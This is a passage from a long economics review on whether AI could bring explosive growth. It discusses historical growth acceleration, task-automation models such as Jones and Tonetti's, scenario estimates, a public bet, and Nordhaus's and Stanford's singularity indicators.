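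The conclusion that growth is much faster now than in antiquity holds despite errors of this size. World output in Roodman's series rises about 46,000-fold, so a starting figure that was wrong by a factor of two would hardly matter. The errors matter far more for judging whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, because that depends on the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, where the figures are weak. Even Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 is compatible with the 0.4 percent a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. A smooth acceleration requires slow growth of about that size, which we can't distinguish from zero using the English data.

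Garfinkel's other objection is that a few discrete transitions fit the record about as well. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, he considers Hanson's three exponentials, three S-shaped surges that each faded, and eras with no regular pattern but a rough ceiling on the growth rate. He thinks the last is the most likely of the three. His review also collects radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Population growth could also slow for long periods. Even *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), which argues strongly for smooth acceleration, reports that the annual growth rate fell from 0.25 percent in 500 BC to 0.07 percent in AD 500.

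Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, even though any positive b leads to explosive growth. He also objected that comparing how well two curves fit requires saying how large and how persistent the random errors should be. A model with three eras has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. But Roodman accepted that acceleration may have come in episodes, and said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, reached a similar view in *A note on historical economic growth*, concluding that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

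The episodic view doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate again. Hanson holds it and expects a dramatic acceleration. Roodman puts significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. DeLong (2013) argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that the great rupture was the long nineteenth century and that people may never again see such profound change so quickly. If growth has accelerated only two or three times, there are too few cases to choose between these expectations.

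### Why the acceleration stopped

Smooth acceleration also does not fit more recent data well. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) plots the reciprocal of world output, which falls in a straight line if b is 1. The line fits from AD 1000 to about 1955, after which output drops below the predicted path and grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. An essay about this change on the forum LessWrong is titled *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*.

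The usual explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that population growth slowed. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–2020. Kremer's feedback works only if extra output leads to more people, but in most of the world richer families now have fewer children. In Jones's formula, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, so growth accelerates only as long as rising output keeps raising population growth. Once that stops, more output no longer brings more researchers in the same way.

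Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used this explanation to connect the long record to AI. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy, and set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. Output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, while growth in world output accelerated over 10,000 years. Davidson argued that the same theory accounts for both. For most of history, as the world grew richer, it gained more labour, capital and technology, and each helped to increase the others. Once birth rates fell, greater wealth no longer increased the supply of labour, and growth became roughly steady.

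AI could restore the loop, because extra output could pay for computers that run more AI researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that AI systems can copy themselves, so population need no longer be the main limit. In this account, we would expect steady growth while the feedback was broken, so the steady growth since 1870 is weak evidence about what would happen if AI restored it. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that this holds even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers can rise with output.

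The explanation is plausible, since the fall in birth rates is well documented and came at about the right time. But it was made after the fact and covers a single slowdown. The account of the earlier acceleration also has a weakness, because Bouscasse and colleagues found that English population growth responded very little to income. Doubling real incomes raised it by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and a population hit by plague took more than a century to recover half its losses. Such a slow feedback could still drive acceleration over ten thousand years, but it doesn't easily explain why growth rose so much between 1600 and 1900. Something else must have contributed, such as printing, trade, coal or a new attitude to science, and those changes look more like Hanson's and Garfinkel's episodes than Kremer's steady loop.

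Computing capacity could grow in response to higher output within a few years, far faster than a population can. The feedback through AI might therefore be stronger than the one Kremer described, provided that machines can replace researchers in all the work that limits discovery. Economists cannot test that condition directly with data on past growth.

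## What do growth models fitted to the past predict for AI?

Economists can examine that condition indirectly by estimating how much automation has contributed to growth so far, building a model around the estimate, and using it to project future growth, with AI treated as the latest form of automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) did this for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, AI may eventually end the present growth regime, but this takes decades.

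### The task model

The model treats production as a long list of tasks. Making cars, for example, requires welding, painting, bookkeeping and management. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, or $3 per invoice. A machine that costs $20 an hour and processes five costs $4 per invoice, so the firm keeps the clerk. Once the machine can process seven an hour, its cost per invoice falls to about $2.86 and the firm automates the task. A large enough rise in the clerk's wage would have the same effect.

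Switching from the clerk to the machine saves little at first, because it happens when the two cost nearly the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task where the clerk would have improved slowly or not at all.

The tasks then combine into total output:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of individual tasks, and the α terms are weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, the exponent is negative and every task is essential. With two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, for example, the equation becomes:

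1/Y = 0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂

If both tasks start at 1, total output is 1. Raising the first task to 10 raises total output to only 1.82, and even an infinite amount of it would raise the total to 2. Further progress on the first task adds little because the second has become a weak link.

### What happens when some tasks become free

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the most extreme kind of automation, in which machines do some tasks at no cost and in unlimited quantity. In a competitive economy, each term on the right-hand side of the equation, divided by the total, equals that task's share of costs. Suppose the tasks about to become free have a combined cost share of s. As their output goes to infinity, their terms go to zero, because the exponent is negative. The sum shrinks to (1 − s) times its old value. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) to recover output gives:

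new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The proportional gain is therefore (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) − 1. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ = 0.5, if everything software does became free, GDP would rise by 1/0.98 − 1, or about 2 percent.

The formula assumes that the output of all the other tasks stays the same. But if some tasks became free, the people and equipment that used to do them would be available for other work. If they could all move to the remaining tasks without loss, the output of those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the total gain would be (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) − 1. The table shows the gain with and without this move.

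| Cost share of the free tasks | σ | Gain if other tasks stay the same | Gain if freed resources move to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 50 percent | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

Jones's essay gives the same 19 percent gain as the table for replacing all cognitive labour, so his calculation is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.3, the baseline value in his paper with Tonetti, the gain would be 35 percent. That paper also reports a gain of 18 percent for a smaller case, in which free cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP.

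Spread over twenty years, the 138 percent gain in the last column would add more than 4 percentage points a year to growth, whereas the 19 percent gain would add less than one. Perfect reallocation is as unrealistic as none, since many accountants would make poor electricians and would need years to retrain. But the remaining tasks limit output, so the gain depends heavily on how quickly workers can move into them.

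The gain also depends on the elasticity, σ. In Jones and Tonetti's example with a third of GDP, the gain is 14 percent if σ is 0.25, 50 percent if it is 0.5 and 238 percent if it is 0.75. If σ is one or more, the gain is infinite. Economists have not measured σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. These average about 0.3 in one survey and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent work. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is. The share of income paid to computers has shrunk despite enormous gains in their power, which also suggests that σ is below one.

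### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is growth from people getting better at given tasks and from any other source of productivity. The second part is the extra growth from using machines, which improve faster than people do. To separate the two, the economists needed to know what share of tasks firms had automated in each decade, which no statistical agency records.

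They used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. People could in principle do all of these tasks, which had existed since at least 1950. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in the US private sector in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In 2023, people earned 58 percent of income for the 19 percent of tasks they still did, which illustrates how expensive weak links become.

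Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. In the model, automation contributes 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. With a baseline that low, machines must account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP, and must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

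Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The output of those tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen to roughly zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. After that, better machines would have made little difference. TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower, a drop of about 1.0 percentage point a year.

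This result depends heavily on the AI tool's answers. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the calculation shows only that machines improved at least 0.1 points faster than people, and the baseline could explain nearly all TFP growth. The result also depends on σ. The loss from freezing automation is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if it is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random error but not a tendency of the tool to call too many tasks automated.

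The economists call the paper preliminary and warn on its title page that the numbers may change. The version described here is dated 29 March 2026, and the numbers had already changed by then. In February, the economists attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave.

### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function like the one in Jones's earlier work. Research uses ordinary goods and services, so automating production also automates research. More ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output is used for more research.

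Their first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of the private sector. Growth rises from 2.0 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. They ran the simulation three times, assuming that machines eventually do every task, that people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first case and eventually falls to about 0.5 percent in the second. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so if the model is right, economists will not be able to tell from this century's growth figures which path the economy is on.

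In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run US rate. The simulation assumes that the whole economy automates at the computer industry's pace from the start, so it leaves out the time AI would need to bring other industries up to that pace.

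The number Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. If it is below one, and people keep a shrinking share of tasks, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 in the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth in the historical simulation is therefore 0.95/0.05, or 19 percent a year. So the supposedly cautious simulation also leads to extremely fast growth, but hardly any of the acceleration happens this century.

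That long-run figure is very sensitive to Φ. A Φ of 0.8 would give 4 percent growth, 0.9 would give 9 percent, and anything above one would make growth explosive. Data on past automation cannot determine Φ precisely enough to choose among these outcomes. The slow start is more robust, because weak links hold growth back for decades in both simulations.

### Adding up the tasks

Other economists add up the savings task by task instead of simulating the whole economy. They rely on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small fall in the cost of a task raises aggregate productivity by approximately the saving multiplied by the task's share of total costs. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 percent over ten years uses this method, which doesn't require a value for σ.

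Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach in 2024 but disagreed with some of Acemoglu's choices of data. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel found that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The same theory can produce such different results because it multiplies several uncertain numbers, including the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks that firms will find worth automating, and how much firms will save. Doubling all three would multiply Acemoglu's result by eight.

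Both calculations cover the next ten years and mostly concern AI like today's. They include the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply but leave out any acceleration of research. They are reasonable estimates of what AI would do if it improved only moderately, but we can learn little from them about AI that could do most cognitive work.

Korinek and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a much wider range of assumptions in the scenarios they wrote for Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In the substantial scenario, AI at the start of 2030 can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks, firms use it for 40 percent of the work on those tasks, and it lowers unit costs by about 36 percent. That cost reduction is 0.45 in logarithms, and labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, so Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises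 by more, mainly because automated work draws in additional capital.

The next table compares the three scenarios. The growth rates are from *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), an essay published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, and the dollar amounts, at 2025 prices, are from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Annual GDP growth reached | GDP in 2030 |
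|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 2.4% | $34.1 trillion |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 5.4% | $36.3 trillion |
| Extreme | +32% | 15.4% | $44.4 trillion |

Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate slightly below the modest scenario and Aghion and Bunel's near the substantial one. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and adoption, and the median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario.

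Jones also co-wrote this paper, but its substantial scenario raises GDP by 8 percent in 2030, while his simulation with Tonetti doesn't put income 13 percent above trend until 2060. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from historical data, whereas the user chooses it in the Anthropic model. The scenarios show what would follow if AI spread at a given speed, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to them.

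AI's effect on research is small even in the extreme scenario, partly because the model sets research spending as a share of GDP. If AI makes the economy 5 percent richer, research input rises by 5 percent and TFP growth goes from 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent. In the extreme scenario, the extra research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but in 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think these effects are probably a lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, so AI affects only cognitive work in the model.

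Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the note accompanying *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay. Anthropic first approached him after he had finished the essay, and his simulations with Tonetti also predate the job.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider AI that can do nearly everything human workers do. In existing growth models, firms can build more factories and computers but not more people, so capital has diminishing returns. A second computer for each worker, for example, adds less than the first. AI workers would remove this limit because firms could produce them like other equipment.

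Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth, the first of which is increasing returns. If an economy doubles its machines and its AI workers, its output doubles even with unchanged technology. If the larger economy also discovers better technology, output more than doubles, and the economy can then expand even more. They also argue that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a few years would raise output a lot in a short period.

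Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody could yet be highly confident of it.

Jones and Tonetti don't dispute the central mechanism, since growth also explodes in their model once machines do every task. They disagree about how long the last human tasks will take to disappear and how much those tasks will limit output until then. By contrast, in a later model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent.

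Speed explains part of the difference. Even Jones and Tonetti's estimated 18 percent gain from free cognitive labour would mean growth of about 20 percent if it all came in one year. An economy can therefore grow extraordinarily fast for a year or two through a level effect, even while weak links limit its eventual size.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu published in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy raised a more general doubt. Every growth model contains simplifications that did no harm in the period it was built to explain, and the further from that period economists apply the model, the more likely one of them is to matter. Besiroglu answered that growth has accelerated before, and that poorer countries have often reached double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth shows that an economy can build factories and reorganise work at that speed,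 but those countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast the leading economy can invent.

### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory permits an explosion. They show that a textbook growth model produces one with innocuous-looking parameters. They also believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they argue that five conditions must all hold for it to bring double-digit growth:

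1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a large share of their income on the things that firms automate.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy large amounts of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Past technologies give reason to doubt that automation will be fast. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) notes that American industry took about fifty years to fully switch to electricity, and that automatic machines took almost a century to replace telephone operators. He argues that explosive growth would require almost frictionless adoption.

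The spending condition is the problem of weak links seen from the consumer's side. GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate of different goods, weighted by their share of spending. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 50 percent a year and everything else grows by 2 percent. If automated goods make up 20 percent of spending, GDP grows by 11.6 percent. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 10 percent, GDP grows by only 6.8 percent, even though the technology is improving just as fast. Spending on other goods may also stay high because people prefer a human teacher or nurse, or because land or minerals remain scarce.

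Demand is harder to assess. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that the workers whom machines replace are also the customers of the firms that replace them. But the lost income goes to the owners of the machines, and total demand falls only if they neither spend nor invest it. The Bennett School essay makes a related criticism, that the Anthropic scenarios and most economic work on AI rarely address what people will want the extra productivity for.

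Moll and Imas are probably wrong that a short burst of double-digit growth requires all five conditions. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with hardly any contribution from faster research. Sustaining such growth for decades would be harder, because the gains from automating existing tasks run out.

Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent growth a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say they are not making a forecast. At that rate, incomes would double in about 15 years, whereas growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. Although Moll and Imas are sceptical of explosive growth, their baseline is well above both the 2 percent trend and what most economists expect.

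Moll has also bet money on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't qualify. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 and Moll's $240,000. At these odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the probability of such growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's if it is below.

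The bet's threshold is so high that Moll would win comfortably even if growth reached 10 percent, a rate that would end the present growth regime. MacAskill would only just win under Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which total GDP grows 15.4 percent, or about 15 percent per person. The bet therefore tests a forecast of explosive growth and will leave the business-as-usual view largely untested.

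### Do parameters from the past still apply?

Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation assumes that AI will leave the basic parameters of growth unchanged. Coey (2026) questions this in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He considers the model a sensible way to measure past automation but sees little in it that is specific to AI. The exponent λ describes duplication in research, φ describes the effect of old ideas on new ones, and both reflect how human researchers work. AI might raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, or raise λ by helping them choose experiments better.

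In the model, Φ is proportional to λ/(1 − φ), which equals 1/3 because Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2. If AI raised φ only to −1.8, the ratio would be 0.357 and Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.02, so the historical simulation would end in an explosion instead of steady growth. This change in φ is small compared with the uncertainty in φ even without AI. It would hardly affect the next few decades, though, because growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is close to one.

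Coey's other objections could matter sooner. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to concentrate on the bottlenecks. If the remaining human tasks become very expensive, inventors can earn the most by automating them. The model also has no separate stock of AI workers that firms can expand, and AI research in it can't improve AI faster than it improves everything else. Coey concedes that he suggests extensions without building them, so his objections show that the slow path is uncertain but not how much faster growth would be.

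A blogger at Bayesian Investor who heard Jones speak thinks automation will happen faster than Jones and Tonetti assume. He appears to be discussing another version of the paper, with σ at 0.2 and growth of 13 percent by 2040 in its fastest scenario. He expects at least 30 percent by then. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will spend several more decades caring for dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens. The blogger expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at any such tasks that economic growth requires. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would barely reflect it.

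If he is right, the value of σ soon stops mattering, because people are no longer the weak links. Energy or materials might limit growth instead. His forecast depends on robots. He infers from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks that progress on physical work will follow, because he believes software was the main obstacle and hardware is now an ordinary engineering problem. Evidence about cognitive tasks supports the claim about software much better than the claim about hardware.

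No model calibrated to past data could reproduce his forecast. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. To reduce that share to 1 percent by 2030, firms would have to automate the remaining tasks at a rate of about 42 percent a year, ten times the average rate in the computer industry. The same reduction would take about 70 years at the computer industry's rate and more than 170 years at the private sector's historical rate.

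## Which economic indicators should move first if growth is about to accelerate?

Economists can look for signs that growth is about to speed up even if they can't predict how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, drew up the best-known list of these signs. He was looking for an economic singularity, a point after which improvements in information technology cascade through the economy and growth keeps rising. For his calculations, he set the threshold at growth of 20 percent a year.

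Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets out a model, a series of tests and US data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015. The figures quoted here come from this draft. The final article (Nordhaus 2021) appeared under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In the draft, Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. In the final article's introduction (reproduced in the 2024 blog post *Professor Nordhaus*), he calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning.

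### How growth can accelerate without faster invention

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate. There are two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, and the other is essentially labour, which stands in for everything else. If K is the quantity of information capital and A is the quality of each unit, effective capital is A × K, and:

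growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

As in the growth-accounting identity, α is the capital share. The difference is that all technological progress here takes the form of better capital.

The outcome depends on σ, which in this model is the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour, not between tasks. As information capital gets cheaper, firms buy more of it. If σ is above one, they buy so much more that capital's share of income rises. The fast-growing input then has more weight in the equation, so output grows faster. If σ is below one, the fall in price outweighs the rise in quantity, capital's share shrinks, and growth slows towards the growth rate of labour.

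The speed of the change follows from the formula for how the two inputs combine:

growth of α/(1 − α) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × (growth of effective capital − growth of labour)

If effective capital grows 10 percentage points a year faster than labour and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1.25, capital's share of income takes about 90 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the 10-point gap, which is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percent a year. To reach an 80 percent capital share, the ratio must grow sixfold, from 40/60 (0.67) to 80/20 (4). The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and 1.79/0.02 is about 90.

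If σ is 0.5, then (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and the ratio shrinks by 10 percent a year. The table shows both cases for an economy with a constant amount of labour.

| Year | Capital share, σ = 1.25 | Growth, σ = 1.25 | Capital share, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.0% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 45% | 4.5% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 55% | 5.5% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 69% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
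| 90 | 80% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In this table, effective capital grows at a fixed 10 percent a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, A alone grows by 10 percent a year, and K also grows because firms invest part of their output in more capital. If K grows by 5 percent a year, effective capital grows by 15 percent, and the capital share reaches 80 percent after 60 years instead of 90 years.

Investment also speeds up over time. Once capital earns nearly all income, output is roughly proportional to A × K, so each unit of capital produces 10 percent more every year. An economy that saves a constant fraction of its output therefore expands its capital at a faster rate each year. If capital is growing by 10 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent. Seven years later, output per unit of capital has doubled, so capital grows by 20 percent and output by 30 percent. After another seven years, capital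 grows by 40 percent and output by 50 percent.

With labour constant and σ at 1.25, growth in the simulation becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Wages are rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, but workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Growth rises without limit, but unlike in Roodman's equation for world output, output never becomes infinite at a definite date.

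### Six tests on the supply side

Nordhaus worked out what this process would look like in US data and checked six signs.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
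| Capital share rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | Positive |
| Unmeasured progress in IT showing up as TFP growth in other industries | No general acceleration | Negative |

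The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most, because the model produces no singularity unless it is above one. Estimates depend on whether we assume that technological progress favoured one of these inputs, and that assumption is hard to check. Capital per worker rose for most of the last century, and capital's share of income has also risen since about 1980. If progress favoured neither input, these trends imply that firms can easily replace labour with capital, and Nordhaus estimates an elasticity of 1.19 for 1965–2014. His estimate drops to 0.83 when he allows for progress to have favoured one input, since that could explain part of the rise in capital's share. All his estimates that allow for such a bias are below one, although several are not significantly so. His own model assumes a very strong bias, since only capital improves.

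Studies by other economists are inconclusive. Nordhaus cites one estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and another of 1.25 from international data. Both exceed the 0.3 baseline that Jones and Tonetti drew from such estimates.

The results for information capital are also mixed. Since 1929, its share of the capital stock has generally risen as its relative price has fallen, which suggests an elasticity above one. But between 2000 and 2015, the elasticity was 1.25 for software and only 0.60 for computers. Information-processing equipment also fell from 4.5 percent of the capital stock in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012, so the evidence for an elasticity above one depends on software and research.

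The last test in the table addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers do. If airlines use computers that are improving much faster than statisticians realise, they will carry more passengers with what looks like the same equipment, so their measured TFP will accelerate. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries between 1987 and 2014. TFP growth in computers and electronics slowed from 11.0 percent a year before 2000 to 4.5 percent afterwards.

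This test can't detect unmeasured benefits that go directly to consumers. Nordhaus estimates that household purchases of information technology are about 2.5 percent of GDP and assumes, as an upper bound, that statisticians understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. He concludes that measured aggregate growth would be too low by 0.025 points, but 2.5 percent of 10 is 0.25 points, ten times as much. That would be a quarter of measured TFP growth in 2000–2014, which is large enough to matter for the debate about slow productivity growth but too small to hide growth of 20 percent.

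The model also predicts that wages should accelerate, but real wage growth in private business slowed from 2.6 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.5 percent in 2000–2013.

### Consumer spending

Growth could also rise if consumers spent a larger share of their income on products that improve quickly. The economist William Baumol described the opposite tendency, in which spending shifts towards activities with little productivity growth, such as live performance, and slows the whole economy. Nordhaus calls the favourable version "Baumol's cost euphoria". It matches one of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth, that people keep spending heavily on what firms automate.

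He tested for it with up to 90 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 onwards. Through 2012, a category whose relative price fell by 10 percent lost about 4 percent of its share of spending. This shift slowed consumption growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In the most recent period, 1990 to 2013, categories whose relative prices fell tended to gain share instead, though this result could be due to chance.

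Computers were an exception. Their relative price fell by about 10 percent a year, and their share of spending rose from 2.0 to 2.6 percent in the decade after 2000. When a product line grows 10 points faster than the rest, a gain of 0.6 percentage points in its spending share adds just 0.06 points to consumption growth. Even if spending shifted strongly toward such products, growth would only approach that of the fastest-improving industry, so acceleration without limit requires substitution in production.

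### A century away?

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate how far off the singularity was. Capital's share of income was about 40 percent, and if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital, which combines information-processing equipment and intellectual property, rose from 4.6 percent of the capital stock in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. If that share kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would reach 80 percent after roughly another 140 years.

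Robin Hanson expects another acceleration, based on his theory of separate growth eras, but he took the results seriously. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on a different version of the paper, he counted four of the six predictions as rejected and said the best estimates of the elasticity are below one. He also pointed out that this is far from the only possible model of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find an equally simple one that fits the data better.

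### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is a web page that updates a similar set of indicators every month. The lab is looking for transformation, which its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) defines as explosive growth driven by AI, with capital replacing labour so well that capital accumulation alone can sustain growth.

They kept three of Nordhaus's six signs: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. They dropped the elasticity because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. They also dropped unmeasured productivity because no regular series exists, although they hope to add one.

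The Stanford researchers also dropped the ratio of capital to output because its direction is ambiguous. Nordhaus expects it to rise, while they think it may eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more. In his equations, the ratio rises at first and then levels off if statisticians fully adjust capital for quality, but it eventually falls by 10 percent a year if they only count machines. His negative result is therefore some evidence that the economy is not in the early stage of his model, but a falling ratio would not always rule out an acceleration.

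The tracker has twelve series. On 1 July 2026, their grades were:

| Grade | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry; primary energy consumption |
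| Contradictory evidence | None |

A product's network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of its price that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a $100 device costs its maker $50 for parts, $20 in wages and $30 in payments to owners of capital. If the parts suppliers pay half their revenue to owners of capital, the device's network-adjusted share is 30 + 25, or 55 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines without any human labour.

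These two series therefore come closest to measuring the mechanism behind explosive growth, and neither is rising. The capital share in electronics is flat or slightly down, and the highest capital share in any industry is below its level earlier this century. The rise in the capital share of the whole economy doesn't seem to come from the automation of electronics production.

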